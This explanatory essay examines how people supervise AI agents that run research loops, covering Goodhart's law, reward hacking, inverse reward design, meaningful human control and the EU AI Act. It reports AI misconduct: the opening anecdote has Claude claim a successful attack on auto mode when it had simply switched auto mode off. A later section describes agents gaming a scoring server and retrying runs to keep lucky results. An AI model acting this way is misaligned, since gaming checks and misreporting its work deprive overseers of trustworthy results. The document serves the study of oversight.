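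One researcher used Claude Code to look for ways to subvert its auto mode, which reduces permission requests. Claude reported that it had succeeded, and the researcher asked it to refine the attack. A few exchanges later, the researcher became suspicious, searched the conversation and found that Claude had simply turned auto mode off. A metric that counted successful attacks would have included this one.

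To catch this sooner, researchers would need an accurate record of what the agents did, because an agent's own summary may leave out the important part. They would also need a display of the main lines of work and the decisions behind them. They could then intervene where their judgement matters most, perhaps to question an assumption before 50 experiments depend on it. The proposal sets out questions for user studies and other research, but has no results yet showing that people would catch more errors this way.

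Guidance can also turn into another kind of approval. The same researcher noticed a tendency to pick one of the next steps the agent offered instead of typing a new one.

### What closer supervision costs

The main objection to closer oversight is that it is slow. Bainbridge noted that if people are to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it has to work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even when others would be more efficient. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too. Interference can also harm the work. In a weak-to-strong experiment, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one, Anthropic's agents did worse after people imposed a workflow on them. And a laboratory that keeps people involved may fall behind one that doesn't.

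These are good reasons not to approve every step, but weaker reasons not to guide the work at a few important points. Eight decisions a week at half an hour each would take a supervisor four hours. A supervisor who questions an assumption still leaves the agent free to choose how to test it, so the finding about imposed workflows may not apply.

The hard part is choosing the eight decisions. If the agent chooses them, the supervisor depends on the same judgement that the review is supposed to check. Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem with asking an agent to pick the most important papers for a safety assessment. If the supervisor chooses them, they need to understand the work well enough to see where it could go wrong, which takes the kind of practice that Bainbridge feared automation would remove.

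Even four hours may be too much for a faster training recipe, since the tests are quick and a bad change is easy to undo, but it is very little for deciding whether to release a powerful AI system, given the harm a wrong decision could do.

It is still unclear how many more errors guidance would catch. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help settle this. Non-experts would work with agents on research problems that experts solved too recently for the agents to have learned the answers. By varying how the teams divide and review the work, researchers could see which arrangement most often leads to the correct result.

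## Whether AI should also choose the objectives

People who want close supervision of AI agents and people who want very little mostly agree that a person should choose the objective. Karpathy writes program.md himself, and Anthropic's staff decide what Claude should help them build. But agents are starting to take over parts of this job. Some have replaced a metric whose scores had come too close to the maximum to show further progress. In one experiment, AI agents doing research did not benefit from research directions that people gave them.

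Whether AI agents should take over more of the choice of objectives depends on their competence and their authority, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for cancer in scans. For every 1,000 scans, one version misses two cancers and sends 100 healthy people for more tests, while another misses five and sends 20. An AI system might predict these numbers better than any doctor could, and experiments could test that competence. But somebody also has to decide whether finding three more cancers justifies 80 more false alarms, and no experiment can show who has the authority to make that decision.

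### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested one kind of research competence, the ability to see what to try next. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude Code on open-ended problems, like finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models read the work up to each of these moments and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could also see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

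Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With only 129 moments, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, which favored the models. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

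The two results together give a rough idea of when to let the model decide. Suppose every moment is either a detour or a strong move, and that Mythos Preview wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves. If a share *d* of the moments are detours, the model wins 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) of the time. This is more than half only if *d* is above 0.68, so the researcher would have to be on a detour at over two thirds of these decisions. Asking the model for a second opinion could help even if detours were much less common, but the researcher would still have to recognise when its suggestion was better, and people on a detour usually don't know it.

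The judge is another weakness, because a Claude model may favor suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result rules out a bias so strong that the judge nearly always favors the model's suggestion. But the judge had the actual outcome of the researcher's step and only its own estimate of what the model's step would have led to.

Even without these problems, the test would be weak evidence of how well models choose objectives, because the researcher had already decided that the crash was worth explaining and the models only had to suggest how to investigate it. Anthropic thinks models might eventually acquire research taste, where Claude still lags behind people, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence for this, though a model could get much better at suggesting next steps and remain poor at deciding what to investigate.

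### Treating the metric as evidence

An AI system could also help choose the objective by working out what a supervisor meant by the metric she wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed a mathematical method for this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their robots follow a reward function, a formula that serves as the metric by scoring each possible route.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so her metric rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought of and gave no penalty. A robot that takes her metric literally may drive straight into it.

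Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the metric as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a metric if it would lead to good results, by her own standards, in the environment she had in mind. In simplified notation, the likelihood is

P(*m* | *g*) ∝ exp(β · *V*(*g*, *m*))

Here *g* is the intended goal and *m* is the metric Alice wrote. *V*(*g*, *m*) is how well the robot would serve that goal, on average, if it pursued that metric in the environment she designed it for. The number β represents how good she is at writing metrics. If β is zero, her choice reveals nothing, and the larger it is, the more the robot trusts that she picked one of the best metrics available. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities of all the metrics she could have written must add up to 1. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards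 from the metric to the goal:

P(*g* | *m*) ∝ P(*m* | *g*) · P(*g*)

The last term is how plausible each goal seemed before the robot saw the metric.

Suppose three possible goals agree about grass, dirt and the target, but lava is harmless under the first, deadly under the second and valuable under the third. Alice's design environment contained no lava, so no metric she might have written would have sent the robot into lava there. *V* is therefore the same for all three goals, and so is the likelihood. If the robot assigned them equal probability before seeing her metric, it still does afterwards. A goal that favoured grass becomes less probable, because Alice would have been unlikely to write her metric if that were her goal.

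Suppose the robot can take a short route through the lava or a longer one over dirt. In made-up numbers, the long route is worth 8 points under all three goals. The short route is worth 10 if lava is harmless, −90 if it is deadly and 110 if it is valuable. The short route scores 10 on Alice's metric, so a robot that follows the metric literally takes it. A robot that averaged over the three goals would take it too, since the average is also 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot compare the routes' worst cases, which are 8 for the long route and −90 for the short one, so it takes the long route.

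In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the metric literally. This held even when Alice had built no lava detector and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target, because it could label some of the lava as target. The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings in the design environment, but lava later registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors.

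This depends on Alice having written a metric that works reasonably well in the environment where she expected the robot to go. The robot must also know which environment that was, and the goals it considers must include one close to her real goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of her errors that leaves out systematic bias. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes explicit the further assumption that the system knows which other metrics the designer could have chosen.

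Getting that last assumption wrong can do a lot of damage. For example, a shopper might buy an expensive bag of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such mistakes across several kinds of human feedback. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one possible and infers nearly the opposite of what she wants. Other mistakes do much less harm, so designers may be able to choose assumptions that risk only the less harmful ones.

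Supervisors of AI-run loops, like the shopper, often have to settle for a proxy. Karpathy, for example, scored five-minute training runs. A system that assumed he could just as easily have scored full-length runs might conclude that he wants models that are good after five minutes.

The robot's caution is also a serious drawback in research. It avoids anything Alice didn't anticipate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this includes a giant pot of gold. They expected the robot would need to ask her follow-up questions. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks about the situations it is least sure of. This would let the robot investigate the gold, but Alice would decide whether it was worth having.

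### If AI knew exactly what people want

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that people should choose which questions science pursues, even if an AI system could infer people's goals perfectly without asking. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their argument doesn't depend on the flaws of current models.

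Heidari and Mohseni think one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world in the service of human ends. From this they derive a two-part test for giving a research task to AI. The first part, human understanding, requires that the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and that it keeps the skills to do so in the future. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. A computer can confirm that such a proof is correct even if no mathematician can explain why the theorem is true. Heidari and Mohseni would call that result verified but not yet understood.

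The second part is human direction. Accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. The public and its institutions have authority over the goals and uses of research, while researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation.

Heidari and Mohseni defend this second part by comparing it to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think people work out what they value partly by arguing about it. A system that announced the right research priorities would bypass that argument, even if people would eventually have reached the same answer.

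The election analogy suits some objectives better than others. Public debate is a reasonable way to settle a country's priorities for medical research, but nobody needs to vote on whether to score a language model in bits per byte. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices if they keep control of the standards and can overrule the result. They also concede that current practice falls short of their ideal, and want to include more people in decisions about research. Until that happens, if an AI doesn't choose the objectives, a few executives or funders often will, and they don't have much authority under the election analogy either.

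People could also die if keeping humans in charge delays a cure. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone fully understands it, as they do with lithium. In an emergency, researchers could suspend the first part of the test and let AI do the whole investigation. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to agree democratically. The researchers would also have to disclose the decision and give priority to understanding the results later. Humans would still direct the research throughout, which makes sense because somebody has to decide whether the emergency is serious enough.

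A rule that people must choose the question is hard to enforce, because nobody can see whether a researcher chose it or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask for a named person who is accountable for the question, can give reasons for it, and has real power to reject the AI's proposals. Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft of their own paper without AI, but she adopted Claude's suggested wording for the two-part test with minor changes. This meets their standard because she is accountable for the test and can defend it. It suggests that an AI could write most of an objective under their rules, so a lot depends on whether the person who signs it could realistically have refused.

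Heidari and Mohseni also don't rule out a larger role for AI in the future. They think that if AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, the wider community would have to decide how to share the job of directing research with them. Being better at research would not be enough to qualify AI systems for that role.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers and lawyers use a broader term, meaningful human control, which became common in debates about autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) acknowledge that the term has no universally accepted definition. They take it to include the power to define an AI system's central aims, which they think must stay with people.

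Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to make meaningful human control precise enough for engineers to use. Their first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and to the relevant facts. They illustrate the factual side with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. To check for tracking, one therefore has to ask what a system would do if the facts or people's reasons were different.

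The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who helped to design or operate it. Modern airliners have a system that steers them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to it in an emergency. A pilot who did not check beforehand whether the system would let him do what he ought to do may be responsible for a crash that he could no longer prevent. If he did check and the design was at fault, the designers may be responsible.

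Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to write every metric. Suppose an agent replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one. The agent meets the tracking condition if it would have chosen a different benchmark had its supervisors cared about something else. For tracing, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) requires that someone understand what the system can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. The agent may therefore choose the benchmark, but a person must understand the choice well enough to take responsibility for it.

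*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also discusses the distinction between reasons close to an action and more distant ones. A system can track the first kind perfectly and still fail to track the second. An agent running autoresearch responds to the instruction to lower the loss in five-minute training runs. Karpathy gives that instruction because he wants a recipe that also works in longer runs, but if he stopped caring about longer runs, the agent would carry on as before.

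Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Their definition also leaves open whose reasons the system should track, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether to choose those of the operator, the designer or the legislature.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the job must be able to

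- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the oversight rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety rules.

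Even then, Article 14 won't give overseers a say in the metric a system optimises. They must be able to notice unexpected performance, which a misleading metric could cause, and they may reject a result or stop the system. But the article ties oversight to the system's "intended purpose", which the supplier defines. If the hospital's scanning software counted as high-risk, a doctor could overrule its reading of a scan but could not use Article 14 to demand a version that misses fewer cancers and raises more false alarms.

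The EU's data protection supervisor similarly defines oversight in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, all of which happen after someone has set the objective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the Act's oversight duty hard to enforce. Suppliers must make overseers aware that they may trust the machine too much, but this does little about the system's design or people's working conditions, which also cause excessive trust. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the competence, training and authority they need.

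### Who should choose the metric

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes that people set the collective goals of research and decide which risks are acceptable, while agents choose their own hypotheses and methods. Funders would reward independently validated progress. It isn't obvious, though, whether people or agents should choose the metric. That choice is often a technical matter, but in the hospital's case the metric determines how many missed cancers count as acceptable. Heidari and Mohseni say something similar about methods, which can involve value judgements about how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences. They think researchers and the people affected sometimes need to make such decisions together.

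Some scientists want to help choose the objectives of AI agents. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, is based on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were happy to hand over repetitive work, such as processing large datasets. But the interviews suggested that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how they operate and how their performance is evaluated. The interviewees were concerned about validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A score for correct answers covers only part of validation, and it would not reveal that an agent had left out contradictory studies or opened confidential files.

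Ai2 has proposed, but not yet built, a benchmark that scientists would help design and that could test for failures like these. The seventeen people interviewed came from an existing network of contacts and can't represent scientists in general. The interviews record what these people want, but don't show whether they would choose better metrics than an AI.

A fairer test of competence would let researchers and models each propose projects, give both sets the same resources, and ask judges to rate the results without knowing who had proposed what. If the models' projects regularly turned out better, it would be hard to claim that people have better research taste. Leaving the choice to people would also mean giving up better results, which might persuade some who now favour it to change their minds. The judges would still need a standard for what makes a result valuable. Nearly everyone would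 accept the same standard for a faster training recipe, but to rate the hospital's software, the judges would first have to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid one missed cancer.

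## Why a metric misleads once it is optimised

An agent may try hundreds of versions of the software and keep whichever scores best on the hospital's metric, regardless of who chose the metric. Goodhart's law predicts that the score will become a worse guide as the search goes on, but it doesn't explain why. The explanation matters because different failures need different remedies.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a metric can mislead once it is optimised, which often occur together. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for errors that happened to raise it. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches conditions in which the metric no longer tracks the goal. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score without changing what made it meaningful. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal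 exploits the metric.

### The luckiest of 1,000 changes

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to a program. Each change has a true value that nobody can see, and its score on the metric is that value plus an error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent keeps the change with the highest score.

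1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
2. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about 4.6.
3. On average, the share of a score that is real value equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. Here that is 1/2, so the winner is worth about 2.3.

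If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the scores have a variance of 10. The top score is then about 10.3, but only a tenth of that reflects true value, so the winner is worth about 1.0. A supervisor who compared the two runs by score would prefer the second, although its winner is worth less than half as much as the first run's.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. It is fairly harmless, though, because a change picked at random would be worth 0 on average, so the agent has made a real improvement in both cases. Searching longer also helps. With a million changes and the smaller error, the winner would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. The supervisor can correct the exaggeration by measuring the winner again with a fresh measurement error, as Karpathy did when he repeated his final training run five times.

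Errors may also depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that for normal variables the real share of a high score is

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of the true values, *b* is the variance of the errors, and *c* is their covariance, which is negative if the errors tend to favour worse changes. When *c* is 0, the formula gives the 1/2 and 1/10 above. With *a* = 1, *b* = 9 and *c* = −2, it gives −1/6. The winner would score about 7.9 and be worth about −1.3, so the program would have done better with a random change.

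A supervisor could catch that problem early, because such a metric ranks changes the wrong way round even before anyone uses it to select them. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule the problem out by assuming that true values vary more than errors. They then find what they call benign Goodhart, in which the score becomes less and less useful for identifying the best change among the very top scorers, but their expected true value keeps rising.

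### When huge errors are not rare

Now suppose that one of the 1,000 changes triggers a bug in the scoring code that adds 20 points. That change scores around 20 while the best of the others scores 4.6, so the agent keeps it. The bug has nothing to do with quality, so the change the agent keeps is worth 0 on average.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so a longer search keeps turning up bigger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, demanding an ever higher score eventually gives a result no better than average. If the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and there is no limit to how good a result can be, the expected true value grows without limit as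 the required score rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They estimate that when errors have heavy tails, selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and an agent that keeps the best of 1,000 changes is even more selective, since it takes the top 0.1%.

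If a metric's error is independent of the true value, the candidate with the highest score is no worse on average than a random pick. That guarantee disappears if worse candidates get more extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average error is zero, yet pushing the metric higher makes the expected result worse without limit. In one version of an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter.

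Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in training chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot to maximise its score from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate each answer, and add a penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot. Kwa and colleagues show that a chatbot could raise its average score with little drift by behaving normally almost all the time and occasionally giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. For example, if one answer in 10,000 scored a million points, the average would rise by 100 even though the chatbot had barely changed.

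Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though the researchers think the errors probably do depend on quality. These results are weak evidence about AI-run loops, where the score often comes from code that may contain bugs.

### Outside familiar conditions

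A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will miss some good shorter ones. This is an example of regressional Goodhart. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. The usual link between height and basketball ability no longer holds at that height, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

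Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons a metric may fail outside the range in which it was observed. It may rest on a simplified formula that was accurate enough within that range, or the world may work differently outside it. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. In either case, a supervisor who checks the metric on ordinary results would find nothing wrong. The check would have to cover results like those the agent is about to produce, which may not exist yet.

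Causal Goodhart can happen even when a metric stays well within its usual range. Longer answers from a chatbot might be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If a reward model learns to reward length, training will produce longer answers that are no more informative, because length was correlated with quality but didn't cause it.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone other than the metric's designer responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a supposed episode in colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The breeders were responding to the payment, not opposing the officials' goal. An AI agent likewise needs no secret aim to exploit a metric. If it is instructed to raise a number, it may do so in a way its overseers did not intend.

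*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described how chatbots trained against a reward model first improved and then got worse, as measured by a "gold" score that stood in for people's real preferences. The paper warned against extrapolating these trends, because they might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which AI systems were still too weak to do in 2022. Kwa and colleagues have since shown that whether strong optimisation backfires depends partly on how likely the metric is to be wrong by a very large amount. Agents have also learned to manipulate their scores, as some did in a 2026 Anthropic study.

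### What the metric leaves out

So far the metric has been the goal plus an error, but often a metric omits part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

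In their example, the designers of a website want advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Suppose, in made-up numbers, that revenue starts at 2, engagement at 4, and variety and community health at 6 each, and that none can fall below 0. Utility is 18 and the proxy is 6. The robot first raises revenue and engagement to 5 each while the other two fall to 5, so utility rises to 20 and the proxy to 10. It then keeps raising revenue and engagement until they reach 7.07 each and the other two fall to 0. The proxy is now at its maximum of 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 18.

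Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually drives utility arbitrarily low, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their assumptions also include that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility stays above some level.

This result applies once the easy gains are gone. A team with slow, buggy software may fix both problems with the same change, so a metric that counts only speed could do good for quite a while. In the model, people can also prevent the loss by revising the proxy at regular intervals, for instance by adding variety to it once variety starts to decline, though they would have to notice the decline.

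*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a case in which an agent grouped items into a hierarchy of clusters. Its metric was coherence, which is highest when the items in a cluster are similar. The agent raised coherence by creating more and finer clusters, until the deeper ones held a single item each and the hierarchy was unusable. The developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even then, in 15 runs and more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three of the developers' criteria at once. The paper concludes that the criteria were in conflict. The agent never questioned whether they were compatible because it took the metric as given.

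*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines what would make a proxy safe even though it leaves out some of what the supervisor wants. A proxy is hackable if switching from one available policy, or way of behaving, to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if no such switch exists.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because if the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the number of clean rooms falls from two to one. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the robot cannot raise it by switching to a set of fewer rooms.

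That safety disappears if the robot can vary its behaviour from day to day. If it cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom every other day, it averages 0.5 on the two-room proxy and 1.5 clean rooms a day. If it switches to cleaning only the attic on six days out of ten, the proxy rises to 0.6 while the average number of clean rooms falls to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such mixture is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two is constant. If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward exist.

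This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if any improvement in it could do harm, however unlikely an agent is to find that improvement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead uses a base policy, which might be how people drive now. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under the base policy, but a system that maximises speed can make commutes longer. This less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts, seems more useful to a supervisor, who usually needs to know whether the loop has left things worse than they were.

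### When the average rises and a vital part fails

Sometimes the metric includes everything people care about but averages it into one number. Suppose the hospital tests two versions of its software on scans from 1,000 patients with cancer.

| Type of cancer | Patients | Found by old version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 900 | 810 | 837 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 80 | 60 |
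| All | 1,000 | 890 | 897 |

The new version finds seven more cancers overall, so an agent that optimises the total would keep it. But the new version misses 20 more of the fast-growing cancers, for which a delay is most dangerous.

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, found such an inversion in a model of the world's ecosystems. An agent driven by GPT-5.5 tried to improve the part that predicts how much land burns. It could use inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, but could not write rules for particular places. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Adding a term that lowers predicted burning was an obvious fix, but the same term can spoil the predictions for boreal (far northern) forests, which do burn.

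In one run, the agent produced an aggressive and a gentler version of the same idea, with global scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within the noise. In the boreal regions, however, the aggressive version's score fell by 0.086 and the gentler one's by 0.004. This damage didn't show in the global average because predictions had improved in other regions.

Srinivasan and Paragiri propose search discipline, which means choosing between candidates by their effects on each part of the problem. Someone or something has to record where each serious candidate helps, where it harms and what distinguishes those places, then test that explanation. The record leads to a verdict, such as that a candidate has the top score but fails in an important region, or that it fails in a way that rules out a line of research.

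They also take the final decision away from the agent. A separate program starts the agent, waits for finished results and sends a summary to a second AI model that acts as judge. The program can then do nothing, send a correction, or reopen a search the agent has ended. In the run with the two fire models, the judge rejected the higher-scoring model and the gentler version was accepted. Written instructions alone had worked less well. In a run without the outside program, the agent still made the results worse in the boreal regions, even though its prompt required regional checks.

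The case for checking regions is stronger than for this particular arrangement. Only one cleanly completed run shows both the inversion and the program acting on it, and Srinivasan and Paragiri leave open how often the program would change the outcome. One of their strongest candidates came from a run without the program. The judge, like the agent, was GPT-5.5, so it may share the agent's blind spots even though it hadn't produced the candidates.

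Checking every region raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless change has a 5% chance of looking bad in any one region, and the regions are independent, it has a 64% chance of looking bad in at least one of 20. So somebody has to decide in advance which regions matter and how large a drop is unacceptable. The choice of groups also matters. If the hospital had divided its patients by age, it might never have seen the problem with fast-growing cancers.

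### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a safety research problem that matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor and teaches a larger, stronger model. The agents look for training methods that let the student do much better than its teacher.

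The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The metric was performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The "best score" is what the student achieves if it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student's best score is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

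Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour for each copy.

Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine could share findings and code. They submitted predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR but kept the correct answers hidden. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

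The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours. They adapted published methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their test-set scores. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be luck, which also inflated the score of the best of 1,000 changes.

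New datasets are a better test, and the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on maths and coding tasks, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human score. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

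The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the student's preferences, and those preferences were too weak in the production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was poor. Because they tried only one method, and only once, it is hard to know whether the others would have done better.

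### Hacks that nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without learning anything about weak supervision. Some used accidental patterns in the data or worked out the answers without either model. Others took advantage of the scoring server, or repeated a training run many times and kept the luckiest result. So one experiment included both selection for luck and active exploitation of the scoring.

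None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, although they had worked hard to make the tests resistant. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks returned.

Researchers often look for shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples that differ from the training data. But on maths and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed this test. The coding test used harder problems from the same collection as the training data, so a quirk of that collection could easily appear in both. The results on entirely new datasets matter more because a method developed for comparing chatbot replies is much less likely to depend on a quirk of a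 maths dataset.

Anthropic says the hacks don't invalidate its results because it detected and disqualified them. That is reasonable for the hacks it found, but nobody predicted any of them, so it is harder to be confident that none remain. Anthropic recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

### Whether evaluation is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to "designing evals", meaning tests on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting. The evidence for this is fairly good for problems like this one. Agents produced ideas easily, including several in directions the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers also say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

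The $22 an hour doesn't include the work people did to build the tests, patch them and look for hacks. A team also can't design its evaluation once and then leave it to the agents, because each patch can lead to another hack. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the proxy. Safeguards that researchers build into later studies may reduce the work.

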